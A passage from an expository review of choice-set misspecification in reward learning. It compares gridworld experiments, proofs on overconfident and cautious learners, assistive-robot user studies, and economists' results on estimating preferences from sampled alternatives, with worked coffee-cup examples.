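The first condition fails in both B classes because the person would choose c* from the assumed set, but the true set doesn't contain it. Swapping the two sets in a B2 or B3 pair puts c* only in the true set, a case the classification leaves out. The classification therefore contains no errors that would offset B errors.

Ordinary mistakes also break the first condition. At β = 4, a Boltzmann-rational person who wants to keep the coffee and chooses from {0, 1/4, 1/2} shows an empty cup about 9 per cent of the time. The set {1/4, 1/2} doesn't include that choice, so the two regrets no longer mirror each other exactly. The simulated people in the gridworlds never made mistakes, so the condition held for all the A pairs.

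The second condition is harder to meet in practice. Errors cancel only if the learner leaves out real options as often as it adds unreal ones. A designer who includes every physically possible movement only adds options, so nothing offsets the A2 errors. Those errors may still help on average, as they did very slightly in the gridworlds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The same designer also makes B2 errors whenever the person can't do or doesn't think of the best movement, and B2 errors had a mean regret of 0.228.

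A designer could meet the second condition by overestimating some people and underestimating others, which might happen if the robot assumed the same set of options for users of very different skill. But the average would then cover the whole group, so users whose abilities the robot misjudged in a harmful way would not benefit from its better results with others.

### A person who stops at the goal

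Random choice sets don't resemble people's real ones, so Freedman and colleagues added an experiment with a more realistic error. In a fifth gridworld, the person considers only paths that end at the goal. The learner assumes the person considered every path that is best under some candidate reward. The two sets differ by a single path, which avoids the lava entirely but never reaches the goal.

The lava-free path, which misses the goal, is the best one under the true reward, so this is a B2 error. The person doesn't think of it and shows a long path that crosses lava on the way to the goal. The learner assumes the person rejected the lava-free path, which counts against any candidate reward under which avoiding the lava is worth missing the goal, including the true reward.

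The entropy change was −0.614, so the learner was much less certain than it should have been. Its regret was 0.666, a third of the reward for reaching the goal. This regret is almost three times the B2 average in the random experiment but well below the B2 maximum of 1.64.

One wrongly included option was enough to change the robot's behaviour. The result doesn't show how common this is, because it comes from one map that the researchers designed to illustrate the problem. They also assumed the bias rather than measuring it in people.

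### Later tests

The learner in all these experiments saw only one demonstration. With more demonstrations, a wrong choice set can do greater harm, as in the coffee example. Freedman and colleagues tested no feedback other than demonstrations. They planned to use choice sets based on real human biases, in larger and more realistic worlds, but as of October 2026 neither that follow-up nor a replication of the comparison between the five classes seems to have appeared.

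The closest later test is by Jonnavittula and Losey, who gave their simulated people realistic limits. In one world, the person could see only nearby areas and so missed lava further off. In two others, a balancing task and a moon landing, the person could change the controls only so often, as if reacting slowly. In the last, the person had to steer three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time.

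In an additional study, ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. One learner assumed that the students could have shown any movement, which is a B2 error here because they could not produce the movement they wanted. It learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations. A learner that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements had lower regret.

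This finding supports the B2 result with real people and real limits, though the participants were a small group of young students and the method's intended users include people with disabilities. The learner with lower regret, and a third that compared the demonstrations only with noisy variations of them, erred towards leaving out real options, which is class A1. The study had no conditions for A2, A3 or B3. Its regrets can't be compared with those from the gridworlds, because Jonnavittula and Losey measured the loss against the best movement under the true reward, so their regret can never be negative.

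Other researchers have tested similar errors without calling them choice set misspecification. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a person who looks only a few steps ahead in a gridworld with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. The person sees only the bottom reward and goes there. As in the peanut example, a learner that assumes the person saw both rewards infers that the top one can't be much better. The paper also covers several other kinds of irrationality. Assuming that all of these people were Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than their irrationality did when the learner modeled it correctly.

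Missing an object is a slightly different problem from missing an option. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who tend to ignore ice. A driver with a strong tendency crosses two icy patches and risks sliding into a parked car. The penalty for hitting the car is as large as the reward for reaching the destination. The driver may have considered every route but misjudged what would happen on some of them. The researchers estimated such tendencies from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, and their estimates were more accurate for ignoring traffic cones than for ignoring parked cars. In their model, people attend to whatever would be harmful to miss, so a tendency to ignore something dangerous shows up less in behaviour.

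*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a more recent study with a real robot arm, attributes the same kind of flawed demonstration to people neglecting part of a task, which they may do because it is physically difficult or because they have too much to think about. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, treats them as poorly specified and asks for new demonstrations that address them. In the user study, this recovered the reward better than asking at random. But a fixed limit on what a person can do may produce very little variation. For example, if the joystick tilts the cup by the same amount every time, the tilt will look deliberate to the robot.

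Some theoretical work covers wrong models of people in general. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases in behaviour, if chosen by an adversary, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* counts only two earlier analyses of this kind, including Hong and Bhatia's, and criticises how they measure the distance between rewards.

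A nearly correct choice set doesn't always give a nearly correct model of the person, so a proportional bound isn't very reassuring. In the lava calculation above, the assumed set contained just one path that the person didn't have. Without that path, the chosen path would have been the only option, with a probability of 1 under the true reward. Including the extra path cut that probability to about 1 in 2,200.

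## Assuming too many options or too few

A designer rarely knows exactly which options a person had, so the assumed choice set will nearly always be wrong. The designer can still choose whether to err towards too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest too many, while Jonnavittula and Losey argue for too few. The two groups also disagree about which mistake makes a learner overconfident.

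Freedman and colleagues had two reasons for preferring a large set of options. First, A2 errors, which add only options no better than the chosen one, helped very slightly on average in their gridworlds. This is weak evidence, because the benefit was smaller than its standard error (about 0.10) and may be due to chance. Second, B3 errors, where the learner both adds and omits options, gave the worst results, and a large set makes them less likely. The case for a large set therefore rests on avoiding B3 errors, and they offered it as an idea to investigate.

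Jonnavittula and Losey focused on assistive robots, such as arms mounted on wheelchairs. Many users have a disability or little practice with the controls, so their best demonstration falls well short of what they want. Most methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) assume that the person could have demonstrated any movement the robot can physically make. For these users, this assumption is a B2 error, and a small assumed set avoids it by leaving out the movements they can't demonstrate.

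### What each mistake does to the learner

Jonnavittula and Losey support their advice with proofs for an idealised case. They assume that the person is perfectly rational, always showing the best option in the true set, and that the learner knows this (β is infinite). They also assume that C_R always contains the demonstration and no two movements earn the same reward.

The demonstration then has probability 1 under any candidate reward that makes it the best option in C_R, and probability 0 under the rest, which are ruled out. The baseline is the entropy of a learner that knows the true set, as in the gridworld study. Jonnavittula and Losey call an overconfident learner "risk-seeking" and an overcautious one "risk-averse".

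Their proof about confidence takes four steps.

1. Suppose the learner overestimates the person, so that C_R contains all of C_H and some further options. The extra options add terms to the denominator, so the demonstration can't become more probable under any candidate reward.
2. Every probability is 0 or 1. A candidate that survives with the true set may therefore drop out with the larger one, but a candidate that drops out with the true set can't come back.
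3. The larger set leaves the same candidates or fewer, and the learner is at least as confident as it should be.
4. If the learner underestimates the person, C_R contains only part of C_H. The denominator shrinks, the same candidates or more survive, and the learner is at most as confident as it should be.

The step from "fewer candidates" to "lower entropy" requires a uniform prior, an assumption the proof leaves out. Entropy then depends only on how many candidates remain. If the prior is uneven, ruling out the most probable candidate can leave the learner less certain than before.

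For example, suppose a robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the user wants as much coffee in the cup as possible, a 5 per cent chance that they want exactly half a cup, and a 5 per cent chance that they want two-fifths of a cup. The user can only pour a quarter or half a cup, and pours half. All three possibilities fit that choice, so a robot that knows the user's real options keeps its original probabilities, which have an entropy of 0.57 bits. A robot that wrongly thinks the user could also have poured a full cup rules out the first possibility, because someone who wanted as much coffee as possible would have poured a full cup. The other two are equally likely, so the entropy rises to 1 bit. By overestimating what the user can do, the robot has become less certain and ruled out the possibility it had thought most likely.

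The worst-case proofs don't depend on the prior in this way. When the learner overestimates what the person could do, C_R may contain a movement that is better than the demonstration under the true reward, and the learner then gives the true reward probability zero. If exactly one wrong reward makes the demonstration the best option in C_R, the learner becomes certain of that reward. Further demonstrations of the same kind can't correct the mistake, because a reward with probability zero stays at zero.

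When the learner underestimates how many options the person had, the worst case is an assumed set that contains only the demonstration, like the A1 set in the coffee example. The learner then learns nothing from the demonstration.

The same assumptions give a stronger guarantee for small sets. If the demonstration is the best option in C_H, it is also the best option in any subset of C_H that includes it. So whichever other options the learner leaves out, the posterior probability of the true reward can't fall below its prior probability. It can fall below the prior when the assumed set is too large.

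The worst case for large sets requires that some candidate reward fit the demonstration. In the published coffee example, the user's quarter-full cup is neither the fullest nor the emptiest in the assumed range. If the robot assumes perfect rationality (infinite β), neither "keep" nor "spill" fits, and Bayes' rule breaks down with an error the robot could detect. With a finite β, the posterior for "spill" approaches 1 as β grows, so the practical conclusion still holds.

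Learning nothing can also be unsafe, because the robot still has to act and will act on its prior. If the prior makes "keep" and "spill" equally likely, the robot has no reason to hold the cup upright. A small assumed set protects the user only if the robot's default behaviour is acceptable or the robot can ask for more information.

### Waiting for people to show their options

A robot could avoid guessing what options a person has by assuming only those the person has demonstrated. Over time, this set would grow to match what the person can do. Jonnavittula and Losey show that this can take a very long time, because people teaching a robot try to give good demonstrations and seldom show their bad options.

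For this argument they drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They scale the rewards in the true set so that the worst option has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, and ask how likely a Boltzmann-rational person is to show the worst option at least once in N demonstrations. The worst option has numerator exp(0) = 1. Its probability is highest when the denominator is smallest, which happens when only one option has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. With n options, the denominator is then e^β + n − 1. The chance of not seeing the worst option in one demonstration is at least (e^β + n − 2)/(e^β + n − 1), so

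P(worst option appears in N demonstrations) ≤ 1 − [(n − 2 + e^β)/(n − 1 + e^β)]^N.

In the paper's example, the user can either tilt the mug or turn it over completely, and β = 5. The user turns it over with a probability of about 0.0067 in each demonstration. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that the robot has seen the mug turned over. The robot would need about 450 demonstrations for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

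The result depends heavily on the reward gap between the options and on how reliable the person is. In the coffee example with cups 1/4 and 1/2 full, the user shows the emptier one 27 per cent of the time, so ten demonstrations would include it at least once with 96 per cent probability. Waiting for the worse option to appear takes longer when people teach well, which is also when a designer would most like to trust their demonstrations.

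Even after seeing both options, the robot may not learn the reward. Suppose the user shows 1/2 once and 1/4 once, and the robot takes {1/4, 1/2} as the choice set, which is now correct. One demonstration favours "keep" exactly as strongly as the other favours "spill", so the posterior stays at 0.50. The robot learns the reward only from how much more often the user shows the fuller cup.

The bound applies to people who are trying to teach a task. A robot could instead ask a user to try the controls before teaching begins and record what they manage to do. Freedman and colleagues suggest a similar procedure in which the robot spots unrealistic combinations of choice and choice set and checks its assumptions with the person.

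### The disagreement about confidence

The gridworld results contradict the proofs about confidence. The table compares the results and the proofs with the coffee example, where the learner that assumes the correct choice set has an entropy of 0.84 bits.

| Assumed set | Class | Gridworlds | Proofs | Coffee example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the true set | A1 | too confident | too cautious | too cautious (1.00 bits) |
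| True set plus options no better than the best one | A2 | too cautious | too confident | too confident (0.53 bits) |
| True set plus a better option | B2 | mostly too cautious | too confident | too cautious with the full range (1.00 bits) |

In A1 and A2, the coffee example agrees with the proofs. The learner rules out rewards by comparing the choice with the alternatives, so with fewer alternatives in mind it can rule out less and tends to stay less certain about the reward.

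One possible explanation is that the gridworld learner allowed for mistakes by the user. The proofs require an infinite β, and with a finite β an extra option can make the learner less confident even when it is worse than the chosen one. Suppose the coffee user's true set is {1/4, 1/2} and the learner makes an A2 error by adding 7/16, which is only slightly worse than 1/2. The learner then expects someone who wants to keep the coffee to often show 7/16 by mistake, so the probability it gives to showing 1/2 under "keep" falls from 0.73 to 0.47. Under "spill" the probability falls proportionally less, from 0.27 to 0.20. The posterior for "keep" therefore drops from 0.73 to 0.70, and entropy rises from 0.84 to 0.88 bits. The learner has overestimated the user's options and become too cautious, as in the gridworlds.

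A finite β explains B2 even more easily. Adding better options lowers the posterior for "keep" from 0.73, and entropy rises until the posterior reaches 0.50. The learner becomes confident of the wrong answer only after the posterior falls below 0.50.

But this explanation would have to cover nearly all of the A1 and A2 cases. The lower quartile of entropy change in A1 was 0.115, so about three quarters of the pairs showed overconfidence of at least that size. Many paths in the gridworlds may have had nearly equal rewards, which would produce the effect often, but this can't be checked because the value of β wasn't reported. Jonnavittula and Losey also ran simulations with finite values of β, and in those the learner that overestimated people was overconfident, as the proofs predict. Their environments and candidate rewards were different, so the comparison isn't decisive.

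An uneven prior can also reverse the result, as in the example with three candidates. But the gridworld learner started with a uniform prior, so this is a poor explanation for the gridworld figures.

The third possible explanation is a sign error. If Freedman and colleagues' program subtracted the two entropies in the wrong order, A1 errors actually made the learner too cautious and A2 errors made it too confident. The results for B2 and for the person who stops at the goal would also reverse. Correcting this one error would make all four results agree with the proofs.

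The misprinted regret quartiles may be evidence of such a slip. Both the A1 and A2 quartiles are in the wrong order, and reversing every sign corrects them. This would happen if someone calculated the quartiles and then multiplied them by −1 without swapping the columns, so someone may have changed signs while preparing the regret figures. The entropy quartiles are in the right order, though, so they provide no similar evidence, and a change of sign in one table doesn't prove an error in another.

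None of these explanations has been confirmed, and as of October 2026 no published correction seems to exist. Rerunning the gridworlds with several values of β would probably show which is right. The answer affects how a designer should read the advice. Large sets would be a safe choice for a designer who knows little about the person if they made learners cautious. But the proofs and the coffee example suggest that, for A2, they make learners overconfident, which would make a robot less likely to stop and ask.

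### What the two recommendations have in common

Both recommendations avoid B3 errors. A designer who only adds options can make only A2 or B2 errors. A designer who only omits options can make only A1 errors, provided that the set includes the option the person chose and the person chose well.

Neither plan works perfectly in practice. A designer who tries to include everything will forget something, just as route-generating software missed many of the routes that travellers took. A designer who tries to include only what the person can do will sometimes add a movement the person can't make. But both plans still help to avoid the most harmful form of B3, in which the chosen option is the worst in the assumed set. A very large set nearly always contains something worse than the demonstration, and so does a small set built mostly from clumsier versions of it.

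The two plans leave different dangers. With a large set the main danger is B2, where the learner blames a person's preferences for what was really a lack of ability. With a small set the danger is that the learner ignores much of what a demonstration could teach it. (Under some statistical conditions, a partial list of the real options loses precision but introduces no bias.)

Whether it is worse to assume too many options or too few depends on the person's skill. Suppose an expert can show every level from an empty cup to a full one, in steps of a quarter, and shows a full cup. A learner that assumes the full range gives "keep" a posterior of 0.98. One that assumes only {3/4, 1} gives it 0.73, the same as for the novice who spilled half the coffee. Underestimating the expert therefore discards useful evidence, while assuming the full range for the novice leaves the posterior at 0.50. A single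 rule for all users will work badly for some of them, so Jonnavittula and Losey build a separate choice set for each user.

### Building alternatives from the demonstrations

Their algorithm adds similar or simpler movements to the demonstrations and then applies the usual Bayesian update. It generates these alternatives in three ways.

- **Noisy deformation.** People press the joystick slightly the wrong way, so the algorithm bends the demonstrated path at random. If ξ is the path, the alternative is ξ + Aσ, where σ is random noise and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend.
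- **Sparser inputs.** Each joystick command takes effort and attention. The algorithm looks for a sequence of commands U that produces a path close to the demonstration with less input, by minimising ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁². Here g(U) is the path that the commands produce and ‖U‖₁ is the total size of the commands.
- **Steadier inputs.** Changing commands quickly is harder than holding the joystick still. The algorithm minimises ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², where uᵗ is the command at time t, so it penalises changes from one moment to the next.

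The number λ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to similarity. At λ = 0, the closest alternative is the demonstration itself. As λ rises in the second formula, the commands become fewer and weaker until the arm hardly moves.

In the coffee task, the user has to make many small adjustments to keep the cup fairly level, and a version with fewer adjustments spills more. The robot compares the user's half-full cup with emptier ones and concludes that the user was trying to keep the coffee in. It can then plan a better movement than any the user showed, because it can use all its joints and the user had only a joystick.

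The coffee example also suggests why random deformation alone may not be enough. If noise raises and lowers the amount of coffee equally, a demonstration of 1/2 produces alternatives such as 3/8 and 5/8. The demonstration is in the middle of the assumed set, so the posterior stays at 0.50. If the algorithm adds a simpler movement that keeps only 1/4, the posterior rises to 0.62. But in real tasks noise probably harms a careful movement more than it helps, so the robot would usually learn something from the comparison.

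The choice of λ also affects the conclusion. If the simpler version keeps 1/4 of the coffee and the algorithm uses no noise, the posterior for "keep" is 0.73. If λ is higher and the simpler version spills everything, the posterior is 0.88. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so the confidence differs only because of a setting an engineer picked. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that these settings need tuning and the right values may depend on the environment.

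A harder problem is that "simpler" may not mean "easier" for every user. Someone with a hand tremor may want the arm to move smoothly, but their demonstrations are shaky, and the steadier alternatives that the algorithm generates are smoother than anything they can do. The robot counts those alternatives as rejected and takes this as evidence that the user likes shaky movement. The algorithm was meant to serve users like this one, but it would make the kind of B error it was meant to avoid.

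### Tests with simulated and real people

Jonnavittula and Losey compared four learners in each of their simulated environments (lava, balancing, moon landing and race cars). The first knew the true choice set. The second used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a choice set containing every possible movement. The third compared the demonstrations only with noisy versions of them, and the fourth used the full algorithm. Each learner chose from a short list of rewards the researchers wrote by hand.

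When the tests were repeated with simulated people of varying reliability, the full algorithm recovered what people wanted from flawed demonstrations. The learner with every movement in its choice set was overconfident, with lower entropy than the learner that knew the true set. The noise-only learner and the full algorithm were cautious, with higher entropy.

In the user study, the ten students controlled a seven-jointed Franka Emika arm with a joystick that moved in only two directions. Each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. One was the coffee task. Another was to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. The third was to stack a marker precisely while the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion.

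The robot then learned from each student's demonstrations using the same methods as in the simulations, except the one that requires knowing the true set. This time it chose from a continuous range of reward weights. The full algorithm had lower regret and estimated the weights more accurately than either of the other methods. Comparing the demonstrations only with noisy versions of them did not provide enough information about what the students had meant.

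The students also saw what the robot had learned and rated it on seven-point scales. They rated the full algorithm higher for learning their goal, behaving intuitively, going beyond their demonstrations and being trustworthy, and they were more willing to use it again. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The study provides limited evidence about whether to assume a large or a small set, because the researchers designed all three tasks so that the students couldn't demonstrate what they wanted. A large set does the most harm in that situation. A fair test of the general advice would include tasks that users can do well, where a small set might throw away useful information. The marker task also mixes two problems, since random noise in the arm can spoil a movement that the student chose correctly.

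### Later methods for people with limited control

Losey's laboratory has continued to compare people's input with nearby alternatives. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to give a person's input a higher reward than deformed versions of it. The earlier user study gave the robot a list of relevant features, such as the angle of the cup, but this method can learn without one. In a user study, participants preferred it to other ways of combining several kinds of feedback. The method still assumes that a person's input is better than the movements close to it, which may be false for someone who keeps making the same mistake.

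Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, instead treat nearby alternatives as actions the person may have meant to show. Their robot learns what action to take in each situation and does not infer a reward. It considers all actions within a radius Δ of each demonstrated action and looks for a simple, consistent pattern of behaviour within those limits. If a student teaching air hockey hits the puck off-centre, the robot may conclude that the student was aiming for the middle. In the coffee example, the robot would treat a cup slightly fuller than the one shown as a possible intention, whereas the earlier algorithm, if it generated that option, would treat it as rejected.

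In tests that included demonstrations from 20 people, this method learned better than other methods that use only the recorded demonstrations. The designer still has to judge the users' skill, because Sagheb and Losey recommend a small Δ for experts, so that the robot copies them closely, and a larger one for beginners. They prove that a larger Δ gives simpler behaviour, but it may also stray further from what the person showed.

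Another approach is to learn only how close each situation is to the goal, without comparing a demonstration with rejected movements. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) do this in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, assuming that a person acts as well as the controls allow and that the robot may not know the controls' limits. A situation k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the value rises towards 1 as the task nears completion. The robot earns a reward whenever it moves to a situation with a higher value, whatever action it used.

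Earlier methods of this kind gave low values to situations that no demonstration included, which discouraged the robot from finding shortcuts. Li and colleagues let the robot explore and identify situations where its estimates are reliable. When the robot passes from one reliable situation to another through unfamiliar ones, it fills in values for the unfamiliar ones. A real robot arm using this method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds using ordinary imitation.

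The method works for tasks in which reaching the goal is what matters. It would help the coffee user less. A robot that measures only progress towards the table would learn to deliver the cup faster, but it would also give tilted cups high values because they appear throughout the demonstrations. It would not learn to keep the coffee in the cup unless an empty cup counted as failing to reach the goal.

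Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the large set of options but allow for people who don't choose the best one. They compare each person with the best behaviour the environment permits, and someone must state in advance the most reward, ε, that the person might lose. A candidate reward is kept if the person's shortfall under it is at most ε. With several demonstrators, a candidate must meet everyone's limit, so adding a person can only narrow the set of candidates.

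In the coffee example, a user who delivers a half-full cup falls 1/2 short of the best possible result under both candidates, since that result is a full cup under "keep" and an empty one under "spill". If ε is 1/2, the robot can't rule out either candidate and learns nothing. If a more skilled user delivers a cup that is 3/4 full and ε is 1/4, the shortfall is 1/4 under "keep" and 3/4 under "spill". The shortfall under "spill" exceeds ε, so the robot rules out "spill", even though this user didn't deliver a full cup either.

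This method also requires a guess about the user's ability. If ε is too high, the limits are looser than necessary and the robot learns less, much as it does with a small choice set. If ε is too low, the robot can rule out the true reward, as it can with a large choice set. For the user who showed 1/2, declaring an ε of 1/4 would eliminate both "keep" and "spill", so in this case the robot could tell that the declared ε was wrong.

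## When a partial list of the real options is enough

Economists faced choice sets too large to handle long before roboticists did. A family looking for a home can choose among thousands of dwellings, far more than a researcher can collect data on. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, showed that a researcher can still estimate what people want from a small sample of the homes they could have chosen. The result applies to the Boltzmann-rational model, which economists call the logit model, and requires that every option in the sample was really available. Including an option the person never had biases the estimate, and observing more choices doesn't remove the bias.

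### One option too many

Suppose options differ in one attribute, x, the reward is w·x, and β = 1. A person has two options, x = 0 and x = 1, and their true weight is w = 1. They choose x = 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1 per cent of the time. A learner that correctly assumes these two options solves e^w/(1 + e^w) = 0.731 and gets w = 1.

Now suppose the learner wrongly adds a third option, x = 2. The best-fitting weight in a logit model makes the average x that the model predicts equal to the average x that the person chose. With unlimited data, the observed average is 0.731. Writing z for e^w, the learner solves

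(z + 2z²) / (1 + z + z²) = 0.731.

Multiplying out gives 1.269z² + 0.269z − 0.731 = 0. The positive solution is z = 0.6604, so w = ln z = −0.41. The learner therefore concludes that the person dislikes the attribute, although they like it.

At the true weight, the learner's model predicts that the person will choose x = 2 about 67 per cent of the time, but the person never does. Lowering the weight to −0.41 reduces that prediction to 21 per cent. This improves the overall fit, even though the model now wrongly predicts that the person prefers x = 0 to x = 1.

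A stronger preference wouldn't correct the mistake. As in the coffee example, the sign of the estimate depends on whether the person's average choice is above or below the midpoint of the assumed options. That midpoint is 1 here, and a person who can't choose 2 can never average more than 1. Even if the true weight were 3, the estimate would be −0.07.

| Real options | Assumed options | Estimated weight (truth: +1) |
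|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | +1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.41 |
| 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | +1.44 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | +1.00 |

Adding a poor option (x = −1) also biases the estimate, but it exaggerates the preference instead of reversing it. In the last row, the learner leaves out a real option. The person chooses 0, 1 and 2 about 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the time. The learner ignores every choice of 2, about two thirds of the data. Among the remaining choices, the person picks 1 over 0 73.1 per cent of the time, so the estimate is correct.

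Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, used simulations to measure the bias from including options that people didn't have. A thousand simulated people, all with a true weight of 2, each made ten choices from at most five options. The learner assumed that everyone had all five. When a tenth of the people lacked one random option, the estimate was 0.22 too low. When three tenths of them had only two options, it was 1.14 too low. Allowing the weight to vary between people didn't solve the problem. When a tenth of the people lacked their favourite option, the estimated average weight was nearly right, but the estimates showed large differences in taste among people who all had the same weight.

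### Why the missing options cancel

Let C_H be the true choice set and D the smaller set that the learner uses, which always contains the chosen option, c. The learner may draw the other members of D at random, so let π(D | c) be the probability that it ends up with D given that the person chose c. Dekker and Bansal (2021) give a short derivation in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, which they credit to a 1985 book by Ben-Akiva and Lerman.

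1. The person chooses c with probability exp(β · r(c)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option in C_H.
2. The probability that the person chooses c and the learner then draws D is π(D | c) · exp(β · r(c)) / Z.
3. Adding up this expression for every option in D gives the total probability of drawing D. Options outside D contribute nothing, because D always contains the chosen option.
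4. Bayes' rule divides the expression in step 2 by the total in step 3. Every term contains 1/Z, so Z cancels.

The result is

P(c | r, D) = π(D | c) · exp(β · r(c)) / Σ π(D | c′) · exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over c′ in D.

Only Z depended on the options the learner left out, so the learner doesn't need to know what they were. The derivation fails if D includes an option the person didn't have, because the person chooses that option with probability 0 and no finite reward makes exp(β · r) / Z equal to 0.

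For each D, this formula gives the true probabilities when r is the true reward. The expected log-likelihood is highest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, so the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true reward with enough varied choices.

### When the correction cancels too

The factor π(D | c) corrects for how the learner drew D. If it has the same value for every option in D, it cancels as well, and the learner can use the ordinary choice formula with D in place of C_H. McFadden called this property uniform conditioning. For example, if there are ten options, the learner might keep the chosen one and draw two of the other nine at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so π(D | c) is 1/36 whichever of the three options in D the person chose. A fixed list also satisfies the property if the learner ignores choices outside it, as in the last row of the table.

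Some sensible ways of drawing D don't satisfy it. McFadden gives the example of a researcher who sorts the options into groups, keeps the chosen one and draws one option from each of the other groups. Suppose a person has one option with x = 1 and four with x = 0, and the true weight is again +1. They choose x = 1 only 40 per cent of the time, because it competes with four others. The learner always compares one option of each kind, and x = 1 wins 40 per cent of these comparisons. Without a correction, the learner estimates w = 1 − ln 4 = −0.39, which has the wrong sign even though every option in D was real.

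The correction returns the estimate to +1. If the person chose x = 1, each x = 0 option had a 1/4 chance of being added to D, whereas if the person chose an x = 0 option, the x = 1 option was certain to be added. The correction therefore adds ln(1/4) to the reward of x = 1, which accounts for all four x = 0 options.

Adding the observed choice to a fixed list, as travel researchers do when their software misses the route someone took, causes a similar problem. Suppose the person can choose 0, 1 or 2, and the learner's standard list is {0, 1}, with 2 added whenever the person chooses it. The learner then uses the set {0, 1, 2} only when the person has chosen 2, so a learner that applied the correction would learn nothing from those choices. If the learner instead treats them as ordinary choices, 2 is chosen every time it is listed, and the learner estimates a weight of 2.43 instead of 1.

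### Limits and extensions

A smaller set gives the learner fewer comparisons, so it needs more data for the same precision. Dekker and Bansal cite advice to use at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter. They point out that consistency is a guarantee about large samples. For a Bayesian learner with few observed choices, they argue that uniform conditioning, with all possible sets equally likely, is enough to minimise the expected loss of information about the weights. Other ways of sampling may do as well, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. This matters more for a robot that sees three demonstrations than for a transport agency with thousands of recorded trips.

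The cancellation of Z also depends on the logit model, in which the odds of choosing option a over option b are exp(β · (r(a) − r(b))), whatever else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It can fail when options resemble each other, and McFadden reports evidence that it failed for housing. If the logit model held for individual homes, the coefficient for how a district's number of homes affects its popularity would be 1. Lerman's study of Washington, D.C., estimated it at 0.49, with a standard error of 0.09. Guevara and Ben-Akiva suggest this is because neighbouring homes are likely to be correlated, which the logit model rules out.

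Their later work extends the theorem to models that group similar options and to models in which weights vary between people. These extensions need further corrections, and Crawford and colleagues describe them as approximations. Varying weights create a selection problem, because people whose sampled sets contain only expensive, high-quality goods probably care more about quality than average. Dekker and Bansal handle this with a Bayesian procedure that estimates each person's weights, so that the logit result applies to one person at a time.

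A method Fox published in 2007 assumes only that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and doesn't use the exponential formula. It compares pairs of options within a subset of the real choice set. It can estimate the relative importance of attributes but can't predict how often a person will choose each option.

### Building the set from past choices

The theorem is useful for a hidden choice set only if the learner can find some options that were certainly in it. Griffith, Crawford and Iaria (2016), in *Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity using Sufficient Sets*, proposed using a person's past choices. If a shopper's choice set stays the same over time, everything they have ever bought was available on every trip. If it only grows, as the shopper discovers new products, everything they bought earlier is still available now. Griffith and colleagues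 called a set built this way a sufficient set. In the simulations with five options, assuming the full set gave errors of up to 57 per cent, while sufficient sets gave errors of at most 1.3 per cent.

The 2020 survey by Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (in a journal issue dated 2021) stated that any set of this kind would give consistent estimates without a correction for how the researcher built it. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, pointed out that this is true only when uniform conditioning holds. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria agreed, and their *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, published in 2022, requires the sets to be symmetric.

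In their example, a shopper buys product 1 on one trip and product 2 on the next. The original method compared this sequence with all four that the two products allow: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). But if the shopper had bought product 1 twice, the method would have used a set containing only (1, 1), and likewise for product 2. The four-sequence set can therefore arise only from (1, 2) or (2, 1), so the corrected set contains only those two. In general, every sequence in a set must produce that same set. This rule sorts all sequences into separate groups, and uniform conditioning then holds.

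The error can be large when people make few choices. Suppose the two products have x = 0 and x = 1, the true weight is +1, and nothing changes between the two trips. Shoppers who buy the same product twice don't affect the estimate, because their sets contain only one sequence. The rest buy one of each. The original method treats this as an even split and estimates a weight of 0, however strong the real preference is. The corrected method gives the two orders equal probability under every weight, so it can't be used to estimate the weight unless something, such as the price, changes between the trips.

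The original method nevertheless worked well in Crawford and colleagues' simulations. This is probably because each person made ten choices among at most five options whose attributes kept changing, so most histories included nearly every real option.

They also re-estimated shoppers' preferences in an example with real purchases of chocolate bars in the UK. When they assumed that shoppers considered every bar, a typical increase in advertising appeared to raise a bar's value by 52.5 pence, nearly its average price of 58 pence. With sets built from purchases in the previous year, the estimated increase was 25.9 pence. Nobody knows the true value, but the theorem provides a test. If the larger set contains only real options, both sets should give the same estimates apart from chance. Price estimates from the full set and from past purchases differed significantly (p < 0.01) for 66 per cent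 of shoppers, which suggests that many of them hadn't considered every bar.

### How much history is enough

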